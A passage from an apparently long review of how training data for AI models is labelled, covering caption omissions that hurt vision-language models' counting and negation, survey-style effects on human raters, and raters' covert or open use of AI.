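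Many keyword matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25". The researchers therefore read 100 matching examples for each kind of information in each collection and estimated how many described something visible. The table gives the estimated percentage of entries that did and, in brackets, the percentage that contained a keyword.

| Training text | Positions | Counts | Negation | Before or after |
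|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1 (0.3) | 1.7 (8.8) | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.9) |
| MS COCO | 3.7 (3.7) | 10.4 (10.8) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 (5.8) | 6.0 (12.4) | 1.4 (5.2) | 0.6 (1.7) |
| Molmo | 2.2 (3.3) | 16.8 (28.8) | 3.2 (6.0) | 0.3 (2.9) |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent of LAION captions. The LAION figures fit the predictions well, but they cover only a few phrases. The search would miss "a street with no cars" and "a dog behind a fence", so the full share of captions with negations or positions must be higher. Even 0.1 per cent of two billion captions is about two million, so LAION gives a model many captions that describe a position, though far more that don't.

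In MS COCO, the task designers caused some of the omissions by telling raters not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture. Such language is nearly absent partly because raters followed these instructions. In LLaVA-1.5's training text, much of it written by GPT-4, many of the discarded matches were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right.

### How models did on the missing skills

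Kamath and colleagues then tested whether models struggle with what captions leave out. They adapted four existing sets of questions:

- Positions: 412 pictures of two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other.
- Counts: 507 pictures of between two and ten objects.
- Negation: 800 pictures, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", only one of them true.
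- Time: 200 pictures, each from either before or after an event.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. Human experts scored 100 on all four sets.

| Model | Positions | Counts | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP, smallest | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP, largest | 28.4 | 59.0 | 12.7 | 52.0 |
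| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". For example, it matched a picture of a red car with "not red" because the phrase contains the word "red".

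Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion pictures, to see whether more training would help. More computing power did not improve performance on positions or time. It helped with counting but only slightly with negation, where the models still got about 87 per cent of the questions wrong. The researchers extrapolate that OpenCLIP would need an impractical amount of data or computing power to reach human scores.

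That is convincing for OpenCLIP, but the paper's title claims too much. The larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 24 points higher on positions than the smaller one, although both learned from the same data. The researchers also acknowledge that trends like these can break down at much larger scales.

They also tested an OpenCLIP model whose training data included captions translated into English, to see whether people writing in other languages fill the gaps. It scored lower than the smallest OpenCLIP model in the table, which has the same design, on positions (27.4), counts (23.3) and time (51.5). It scored slightly higher on negation (15.5), but still worse than guessing.

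The researchers conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things. They may be right, but their test is indirect. The counting pictures came from LAION, so the English-only model may have had an advantage on them. A more direct test would be to search the original captions in each language for number words and negations.

### What raters write when someone asks

Comparing existing datasets can't isolate the effect of instructions, because their pictures differ too. Kamath and colleagues therefore hired people on Prolific to caption the same 100 MS COCO pictures under four sets of instructions. Three came from MS COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the caption collection behind Molmo. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of information. Captions had to be at least eight words long. The researchers then checked by hand how many of the 100 captions contained each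 kind.

| Kind of information | MS COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions asked for counts and positions, and raters supplied more of both. Few raters wrote about absent things, or about what came before or after, unless the instructions asked them to. PixMo's 12 negations are a partial exception, since its instructions didn't ask for any.

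Temporal language rose from 2 captions under the MS COCO instructions, which discouraged it, to 44 under instructions that asked for it. But it was as rare under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which did not ask for it, as under the MS COCO ones, and it was also rare in web captions that people wrote without any instructions. The discouragement therefore can't be the main reason for the low MS COCO figure.

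Longer captions did not solve the problem, apparently because raters used the extra space for more of what they would have written anyway. When the researchers kept the MS COCO instructions but required at least 50 words, 10 of 50 captions gave positions and 25 gave counts, roughly twice the earlier rates. None contained a negation or described what came before or after.

This is good evidence that people can supply the missing information and usually choose not to, so instructions are a plausible remedy for some reporting bias. Even with instructions, raters have to choose which absent things to mention. If most of them mention people without hats, the training data will have few examples of empty shelves. The pictures also limit what raters can count. Most counts were "two", partly because few pictures showed more than two of anything.

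### Whether the omissions cause the failures

It is harder to show that the omissions explain the models' mistakes. The most direct test would be to train two models on the same pictures, one with ordinary captions and one with captions that include the missing information. Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to train models from scratch, so they gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 extra training and tested only counting.

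One version was trained on about 26,000 examples from LLaVA's existing data, of which 6.9 per cent involved counting. The other was trained on the same number of examples, but 39 per cent involved counting, which is about the share of captions that included counts under the new instructions. The additional counting examples came from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions.

The original model scored 49.8 per cent on the counting test, the first version 50.7 and the second 54.4. The second version gave about 19 more correct answers out of 507 than the first, so some of the difference may be luck. The original model's score is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's main results list it as 48.9.

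In a similar experiment in *Counting Circuits* (2026), extra training on artificial counting pictures raised the smaller LLaVA-1.5's score on a test with real photographs from 42.2 to 47.9 per cent, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's from 88.0 to 90.2. Both experiments suggest that models count better after more training on counting, but they don't show how much of the original weakness came from people leaving numbers out of captions.

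The rest of the evidence is an uneven correlation between what the training text contains and what the models do well. Molmo's text has more counts and negations than LLaVA-1.5's, and Molmo scores higher on both. But Molmo also scores higher on positions and on events before or after, though its text has about half as many descriptions of these as LLaVA-1.5's. The researchers point out that Molmo also learned from coordinates of objects' locations, which their keyword search couldn't count. That may explain the result for positions, but it also shows that captions aren't the only way to teach a model about position.

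Training methods may contribute as well. CLIP-type models learn to pick the right caption for a picture from a large batch. If only one caption in the batch mentions a dog and a beach, the model can find it without checking whether there are two dogs or three. The model may therefore learn little even from captions that include numbers or negations, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, *Bi-MCQ* (2026) notes that models kept making mistakes with negation after researchers added captions with negations to their training, and attributes this partly to how the models compare pictures with text.

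Commercial models from 2024 did well on several of the tests. GPT-4o, for example, scored above 90 per cent on positions, counts and time. The developers don't disclose their training data, so the high scores could reflect better captions, larger models or both. On negation, GPT-4o scored slightly below chance, while o1, which generates reasoning before answering, scored 64.7 per cent. That reasoning may explain the improvement, but the two models' training data may also have differed.

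### Counting and negation in models of 2026

Recent models vary widely in how well they count. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for exact counts of objects in photographs. The table shows the percentage of counts that five of them got right.

| Model | 2–10 objects | 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89 | 52 |
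| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67 | 12 |
| Grok 4.5 | 59 | 14 |

These scores come from models set to low reasoning effort, which had to answer with just a number. When the researchers told Grok 4.5 to think step by step, its score on the smaller groups rose to 77 per cent. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted up to about 150 plain black dots correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. So a model can learn to count despite what people leave out of captions.

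The drop for larger groups fits the idea that raters give exact numbers for a few objects and write "several" or "a group of" for more. But objects in crowded photographs are also harder to count, and we can't separate the two explanations using these scores.

Many models that combine pictures and text still handle negation poorly. In *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models*, Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a general tendency to choose captions saying something is present when the right caption says it is absent. They built a test in seven languages and tried a correction called SpaceVLM, which helped most in English, Greek, Spanish and Tagalog.

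Models can also miscount because they rely too much on ordinary facts. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5 per cent. In about three-quarters of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number.

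These models had evidently learned that rabbits have two ears, although people rarely say so, and they gave that answer without counting the ears in the picture. The main tests ran without step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on for four of the models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only about 4 points on average. Captions may contribute to this error because they rarely state counts and so give models little training in counting from pictures, but Alzahrani and colleagues did not test that.

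The models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, such as an animal with three legs instead of four, compared with between 22 and 36 per cent of those with extra parts.

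## How question wording, order and effort change the answers raters give

Instructions affect what raters write in captions. When raters only have to click a button, wording, layout and the effort they are willing to make also affect their answers.

### Four steps from question to label

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps, which Eckman and colleagues apply to labelling. A person works out what the question means (comprehension), searches memory for relevant information (retrieval), uses it to form a judgement (integration) and fits that judgement to one of the available answers (mapping).

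For example, a tweet asks why nobody boycotts the "racist" Redskins, the former name of Washington's American football team. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, used this tweet to train raters. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred of a group or is meant to demean its members. Under their rules, the tweet contains a hateful term but makes an anti-racist point, so raters should label it as offensive language and not as hate speech. A rater could go wrong at any step:

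- Comprehension: the rater thinks "hate speech" means any use of a slur.
- Retrieval: the rater read the rules but forgets the exception for tweets that discuss other people's hate speech.
- Integration: the rater remembers the exception but notices the slur and decides before considering the writer's point.
- Mapping: the rater decides that the tweet is offensive but not hateful, then clicks the wrong button.

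All four mistakes can produce the same wrong label, but they need different remedies. A clearer definition might prevent the first, but only if raters read it. According to Eckman and colleagues, survey respondents tend to skip instructions and definitions, especially when they think they already understand the term.

### Shortcuts and answers that save work

People who satisfice settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of thinking the question through. Eye-tracking studies show that people don't read every option in a tick-all-that-apply list, and shortcuts become more common as a survey gets longer.

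Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions regardless of their content. Its effect on labels depends on the wording. An acquiescent rater will report too much hate speech when asked "Is this tweet hateful?" and too little when asked "Is this tweet acceptable?"

Motivated misreporting means giving a false answer to avoid work. Suppose a survey asks whether someone bought shoes last month, and "yes" leads to questions about the price and the shop. If these questions come immediately, the person soon learns that "no" is quicker and may falsely answer "no" when asked about coats. If the survey asks about every kind of purchase before any follow-ups, the person can't learn this before answering.

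*Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of more than a decade of research, describes a 2014 study that checked people's answers against administrative records. The study found strong evidence that people learned to say "no" when follow-ups came immediately. The records were needed because people might instead have said "yes" too often, through acquiescence, when the follow-ups came later. But people don't always learn to misreport. Eckman and a colleague analysed more than 10,000 people who completed four rounds of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which has many such follow-ups, and found no evidence that their answers got worse.

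In some labelling tasks, raters can save effort by choosing the answer that requires no further work. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), raters had to answer more questions about a comment, such as whether it called for action, only if they marked it "hateful". For *HateDay* (2024), each rater labelled 20,000 tweets and had to type in the targeted group for every tweet they marked as hateful. The three raters for each language or country agreed unanimously on 93.4 per cent of tweets, but they would also agree if they all marked hateful tweets as not hateful to avoid the typing.

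Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came closer to testing motivated misreporting in labelling. They showed 2,784 raters tables from company reports and asked whether a greenhouse gas figure, supposedly extracted by AI, was correct. A random half of the raters had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Raters who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures, including fewer of the wrong ones.

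Their accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, though the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for raters' characteristics. The extra work must therefore have prevented at least as many mistaken rejections as correct ones. Some raters may have been right by luck, because one correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical rule, and they could have accepted it just to avoid typing. Only 21 per cent of raters judged that figure correctly.

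The experiment shows that extra work can change labels, but it doesn't show that raters knowingly gave false answers. Some may have looked for the right value and realised that the suggested one was correct. The evidence for motivated misreporting in labelling is therefore only suggestive, though it is strong in surveys.

### Five versions of one labelling screen

Kern and colleagues tested how the layout of a labelling screen affects labels. They randomly assigned 917 American Prolific workers to one of five versions of the screen, and three raters labelled each of 3,000 tweets in each version. The table shows the percentage of labels that marked a tweet as offensive or as hate speech.

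| How raters saw the questions | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

Kern and colleagues used the same tweets and definitions in every version of the task, but the share of offensive labels ranged from 52 to 59 per cent and the share of hate-speech labels from 27 to 34 per cent. Both shares were lowest when the two questions were on the same screen, which the researchers suspect is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the categories together may have made them distinguish more sharply between them.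 The researchers couldn't tell which, and they regret not testing a version with the buttons in the opposite order.

Raters also tended to flag fewer tweets for whichever question came second. This happened in three of the four comparisons, the exception being offensive language on the two-screen versions. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Beck and others (2022) in which the effect on hate speech was larger. Raters marked 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second. Opinion questions are especially sensitive to such effects because people often form an opinion only when asked.

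To see how layout affects trained models, Kern and colleagues trained the language model BERT separately on the labels from each version. They tested the models on 750 other tweets, using labels from all five versions. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on positive and negative examples, ranged from 77.2 to 80.2 per cent for offensive language and from 68.1 to 70.4 per cent for hate speech.

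The model trained on single-screen labels performed worst at detecting offensive language, even when it was tested on labels from the same layout. This suggests that these labels were less consistent as well as less often positive. For hate speech, the worst model came from the two-screen version that asked about offensive language first, and no layout was best overall.

The models' decisions about individual tweets differed more than these scores suggest. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, agreement about offensive language among the four models trained on separate-screen labels ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Agreement between the single-screen model and those four was only 0.68 to 0.75. Collecting labels on a single screen could therefore change which tweets a moderation system removes.

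### Earlier items and long projects

An item's position in the task can also affect its label. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment by Beck and others (2024) in which raters were less likely to flag a tweet as hateful or offensive if it appeared later. The design couldn't show why. Raters may have grown tired, or a few vicious tweets may have made later ones seem mild. Raters may also have become better at applying the definitions, which would make the later labels more accurate, so a developer who doesn't know the cause can't tell which labels to trust.

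The item a rater has just seen can also affect their next answer. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found correlations between successive labels in three crowdsourced datasets. Raters could be more or less likely to repeat a label they had just used, and a poor item could raise or lower the score of the next one.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for fatigue over several weeks. Three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. The students' agreement, adjusted for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh.

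The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which the researchers interpret as a sign of labelling without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, because perfectly attentive raters labelling tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6, given the final dataset's mix of labels.

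Timing predicted agreement better than anything else the researchers measured. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. The students labelled tweets closer together in the early batches, and later delays coincided with coursework deadlines.

On 901 occasions, three students reached the same tweet within a minute, so they were probably working side by side. The software hid their answers from one another, but they may have discussed the tweets. If they did, those discussions inflated the early agreement, and agreement later fell partly because the students had stopped working together. The study can't show whether this happened because the researchers didn't control when the students worked.

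### Raters copy their examples

Many language datasets consist of questions that raters wrote after reading a few examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 of these datasets. In the average dataset, 73 per cent of the examples followed one simple pattern of words, and so did about 61 per cent of the finished items. In one set of questions about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the raters' questions, although there are other ways to ask.

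Some of the overlap is inevitable, because patterns such as "What is" or "What are" appear in almost any set of English questions. Parmar and colleagues therefore compared questions written with and without examples for two of the datasets. Raters who saw no examples used the dominant pattern much less often, which is better evidence than the overlap alone that the other raters had copied it from the examples.

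Copying can make a model look more capable than it is, because the test questions share the pattern. On six of the datasets, the researchers trained a small and a larger version of the language model T5 using only questions with the pattern. The small version averaged 52.6 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 44.0 on the rest. The larger version scored 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the questions reduced the gap to about 5 points for the small version and 1 point for the larger one. Questions without the pattern may also be harder, which would explain part of the difference.

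According to Eckman and colleagues, examples in surveys help people remember things they would otherwise leave out, but if the examples are all common things, people tend to omit less common ones. A guide for labeling hate speech that gives only racial examples might therefore lead raters to overlook abuse of disabled people.

### Pay and time pressure

Raters paid by the item earn more per hour if they work faster. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinions on Reddit, researchers paid MTurk workers $0.10 to label five posts. They estimated that this took 45 seconds, a rate of $8 an hour. A worker who took 90 seconds would earn $4 an hour, while one who clicked through in 15 seconds without reading would earn $24.

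*Counting on Consensus* (2026), which reviews research on agreement between raters, warns that flat rates reward speed over accuracy. It recommends fair hourly rates based on how long tasks take. But raters without adequate training might have to guess however much time they have. In the survey of American data workers by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, 87 per cent said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

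Bonuses for accuracy have a mixed record. Beck and colleagues paid raters £1.95 and offered half of them another £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The offer made no meaningful difference. The prize was small and most people had little chance of winning it, but raters may also have been doing their best already. A bonus can't help much if raters don't understand the task, and these raters caught 82 per cent of wrong figures that contained a slip such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those they needed to understand the rules to spot.

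Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose paying a bonus to raters who do well on hidden questions with clear answers. They tested such questions on 90 Prolific workers comparing chatbot answers. Workers who got all the hidden questions right were more accurate on the other items than workers who didn't. This gap was larger than the one between workers who passed and failed obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". The study didn't compare workers with and without a bonus, so it doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful.

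### Careless and deliberately bad ratings

A few raters may want the model to fail. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes an anonymous contractor who has worked on models for various AI companies. The contractor either chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose to sabotage the training, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. This is one person's account, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

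Raters who deliberately choose the worse reply distort preference data twice as much as raters who choose at random. Suppose 80 per cent of careful raters prefer reply A to reply B. If a tenth of all raters choose at random, A's share falls to 77 per cent. If that tenth instead choose the reply they think is worse, it falls to 74 per cent.

Random answers can also greatly inflate a rare category. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, 4.5 per cent of the final labels were "pro-Brexit", and the other options were "anti-Brexit" and "neither". If raters picked a tenth of the labels at random from these three options, the pro-Brexit share would rise to 7.4 per cent.

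In *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues (2024) cite estimates of the share of online survey participants who respond carelessly, ranging from 3 to almost 50 per cent. In their own experiment with 812 MTurk workers, a warning at the start did not reduce carelessness.

Labelling projects report a similar range. *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, removed 13 of 173 raters (8 per cent) from one part and 19 of 123 (15 per cent) from another, after checking for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of opinions about how attractive images are, excluded 16 of 145 raters (11 per cent), using criteria that included inconsistent repeat ratings and near-constant scores. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) had the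 highest figure, rejecting 49 per cent of 2,363 MTurk submissions, often because they lacked a meaningful explanation. A few prolific workers could account for many of those rejections, because the figure counts submissions rather than people.

These figures depend heavily on the exclusion rules. *XPASS-Vis* flagged raters who did much worse than the group average. This method would miss widespread carelessness because the average itself would be poor. Time spent is also an unreliable sign of careful work. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy, although longer times went with higher accuracy once they adjusted for other factors. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used mouse tracking to follow how people read pairs of chatbot answers. Raters agreed more when they reread, but less when they spent a long time reading,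 perhaps because difficult comparisons take longer.

In the Reddit study, several prolific workers labelled posts without reading them, even though all the workers had approval rates of at least 98 per cent on at least 1,000 earlier tasks. The researchers explain that employers often approve bad work for fear of poor reviews from workers. The researchers removed anyone who matched the majority label less than 25 per cent of the time and had the posts labelled again. The average share of labels that matched the majority then rose from 67 to 76 per cent in one batch and from 60 to 72 per cent in another.

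Removing people who disagree with the majority tends to raise agreement, so these gains don't prove that the labels became more accurate. The cut-off would also miss many careless workers. A worker choosing at random among three options would match the majority about a third of the time, and one who always clicked "neither" would match it about 78 per cent of the time.

Carelessness is even harder to measure in preference data, where two attentive people can reasonably choose different answers. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that votes from people who don't care are often indistinguishable from honest votes on closely matched answers. Employers can't easily judge a rater by the finished chatbot's performance either. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that this performance reflects many people's work and is known too late.

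Few public datasets let researchers study the problem directly. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) lists only two known datasets that met its requirements of several answers to each question and answers from known careless raters. These were the part of DICES with 123 raters and a survey of MTurk workers. Neither that paper nor the projects that removed careless raters measured how many people gave bad answers on purpose. A rater who always picked the worse reply would stand out by disagreeing with almost everyone on easy comparisons, but one who also chose at random, as Cox's contractor did, would be harder to tell from someone who was tired or bored.

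## When AI suggests, writes or replaces the ratings

AI now does some of the work that developers hire raters for. It may suggest labels for a person to check, write answers that a rater passes off as their own, or do the rating itself. In all three cases, the labels can carry one model's tendencies into the training data of a later model.

### Checking a machine's suggestions

In pre-labelling, raters see a suggested label, usually from a machine, and accept or correct it. Accepting takes one click, so the method should save time. But raters may accept mistakes they wouldn't have made themselves.

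The emissions experiment that Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* also measured how many mistakes raters missed. Each rater checked ten figures presented as AI output, which the researchers had prepared themselves to control where the mistakes fell. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether a good or bad start would change how raters treated the rest. Only the other seven counted towards accuracy, and four of those were wrong.

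Raters caught 82 per cent of swapped digits, about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31 per cent of figures that broke a rule. Majority voting would widen the gap between easy and hard errors. If all raters were equally likely to miss an error, a majority vote of five would accept 4 per cent of the swapped digits and 82 per cent of the rule-breaking figures.

The first three figures did not affect how raters treated the others. But the task had only ten figures, and a rater who has accepted hundreds of good suggestions in a row may become less alert.

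Raters' attitudes to AI mattered more than their demographics or the bonus for accuracy. A week before the task, 1,230 of the 2,784 raters answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with favourable views accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more of the correct ones, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Raters who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views. Beck and colleagues did not assign the attitudes, so sceptics may have been more accurate because they read more carefully. Even so, a project that mostly attracts people who like AI could end up with more of the AI's mistakes in its data.

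The experiment can't show how much time the suggestions saved, because every rater saw them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) included a group without suggestions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They asked 410 raters to label excerpts from community conversations by topic, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated. Raters without suggestions averaged 54 seconds per excerpt from the New York conversations, while those who saw suggestions from GPT-4 took 66 to 79 seconds. Some of the extra time went on a question about whether the suggestions were helpful, but they didn't appear to save any time.

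Pre-labelling probably saves more time when an answer is slow to find but quick to check. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which it cut time and costs. But raters can also add mistakes when they check labels. Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 50 wrong. Raters who correct two-thirds of the errors will remove about 33, but if they also replace 5 per cent of the correct labels with wrong ones, they will add about 48. The developer would have paid for a review that increased the number of errors.

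Suggestions also changed which labels people chose in the study by Schroeder and colleagues. Five raters labelled each excerpt. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by a majority of them rose from 40 per cent without suggestions to between 81 and 87 per cent with them. The share chosen by all five rose from 8 per cent without suggestions to 38 per cent when the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance.

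This made GPT-4 look much better. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the labels of unaided raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen its suggestions. The conclusions about the community changed too. Unaided raters found 4 excerpts in which people said they based their vaccine decision on data, while raters with suggestions found 19.

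Some of the suggestions may have been right, and raters who saw them felt more confident and failed no more comprehension checks than raters who didn't. The task is so subjective that it is hard to tell whether the suggestions improved the raters' judgment or misled them. Either way, the 0.79 is a poor measure of GPT-4's ability, because its suggestions had influenced the labels it was scored against.

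### Raters who secretly use AI

OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI to do their ratings, but some do. Cox reported in September 2026 that several had lost their jobs for it. He spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects that can include more than 10,000 people. One said that "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using AI and said they had "just needed a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

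Catching raters who use AI involves a lot of guesswork. An internal document tells the contractors who check other people's work not to use AI detectors because "They are not reliable". Instead, they look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. Some people naturally write like that, so honest raters could lose their jobs. When the task is to choose between two replies, a rater who asks a chatbot which one is better leaves no text to inspect.

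Academic researchers have the same difficulty. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 said they had noticed AI-written answers, but only five of the 44 had used a detector. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to help fill in the survey.

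Estimates of AI use among online workers vary widely. An early study estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of MTurk workers used AI, but their task was to summarise text, which chatbots do well. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin recorded what 250 people typed and pasted during a survey about drones (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected fewer than 10 per cent of Prolific participants of using AI, but more than 80 per cent of those on MTurk. They couldn't confirm these suspicions, and each group had only about 50 people.

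The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, because the researchers could read workers' conversations with ChatGPT. They matched the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1 per cent of the submissions. About 68 per cent of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the submissions it helped with. The researchers found no increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

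When workers did use ChatGPT, it often supplied the kind of answer that raters give. About half the cases involved choices, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. In 55 per cent of cases, ChatGPT answered subjective questions, such as what the worker preferred or how they would evaluate something. Workers were paid for 99.6 per cent of the assisted work, including all 60 confirmed cases where the instructions banned AI and a payment decision had been made.

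The true rate on Prolific could be higher than 1 per cent, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than other workers do. The rate in professional chatbot rating may differ from the rate in academic studies, since workers used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and expert rating can be longer and better paid.

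Workers seem to underreport using AI in studies. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, about 63 per cent used ChatGPT at least weekly, but only 11 per cent of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. If 68 per cent of the weekly users had done so, as in the chat histories, the figure would be at least 43 per cent. A method that hid individual answers gave an estimate of only 14 per cent, so embarrassment probably isn't the main reason for the gap. People may have forgotten brief uses, or those who donated chat histories may have been unusual.

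AI agents can also complete a whole task without a person. Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues (2026) looked for them among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They flagged 11 to 16 per cent of responses on MTurk and at most 1 per cent on any other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of modern AI. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform affected the data much more.

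Prolific has an interest in that result, since it sells access to human participants and funded the study. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector identified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones in a test. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it. A rival study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that on seven platforms between 6 and 41 per cent of participants failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. Careless people may fail such tests too, and people are probably less careless when a researcher is in the room, so the online figures may overstate the number of agents.

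### AI as the rater

Developers can also openly give the labelling to an AI, as when GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) examined whether AI raters have a social-desirability bias, a tendency to favour answers that sound acceptable over accurate ones. Kotte had three 7-billion-parameter models label tweets and compared their labels with existing human ones using two error rates. The false benign rate is the share of harmful tweets that a model labels harmless, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless tweets that it labels harmful.

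| Model | Hate speech: false benign | Hate speech: false alarm | Offensive language: false benign | Offensive language: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Kotte describes three types of failure. Leniency bias is using the harmful label too rarely, as when Zephyr missed nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets. Overcorrection is using that label too often, as Mistral and Qwen2.5 did for hate speech. Neutrality bias is a shift towards neutral answers on political questions. Human raters marked 67.5 per cent of a set of tweets about abortion as opposed to it, but the models marked only 28 to 44 per cent that way and labelled too many as neutral.

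An accurate total can hide these errors. Zephyr labelled 43 per cent of the 500 tweets as hate speech, the same share as the human labels, but it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others. These errors cancelled out in the total. Kotte also tried telling the models to be fair and avoid harm, to act as a labelling function, or to reason before answering. None of these instructions helped consistently.

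The audit is better evidence that AI raters make lopsided errors than that social desirability bias causes them. If labeling too little content as harmful and labeling too much both count as signs of that bias, almost any lopsided result will fit. The models were also small and, by 2026, old, and some of their apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

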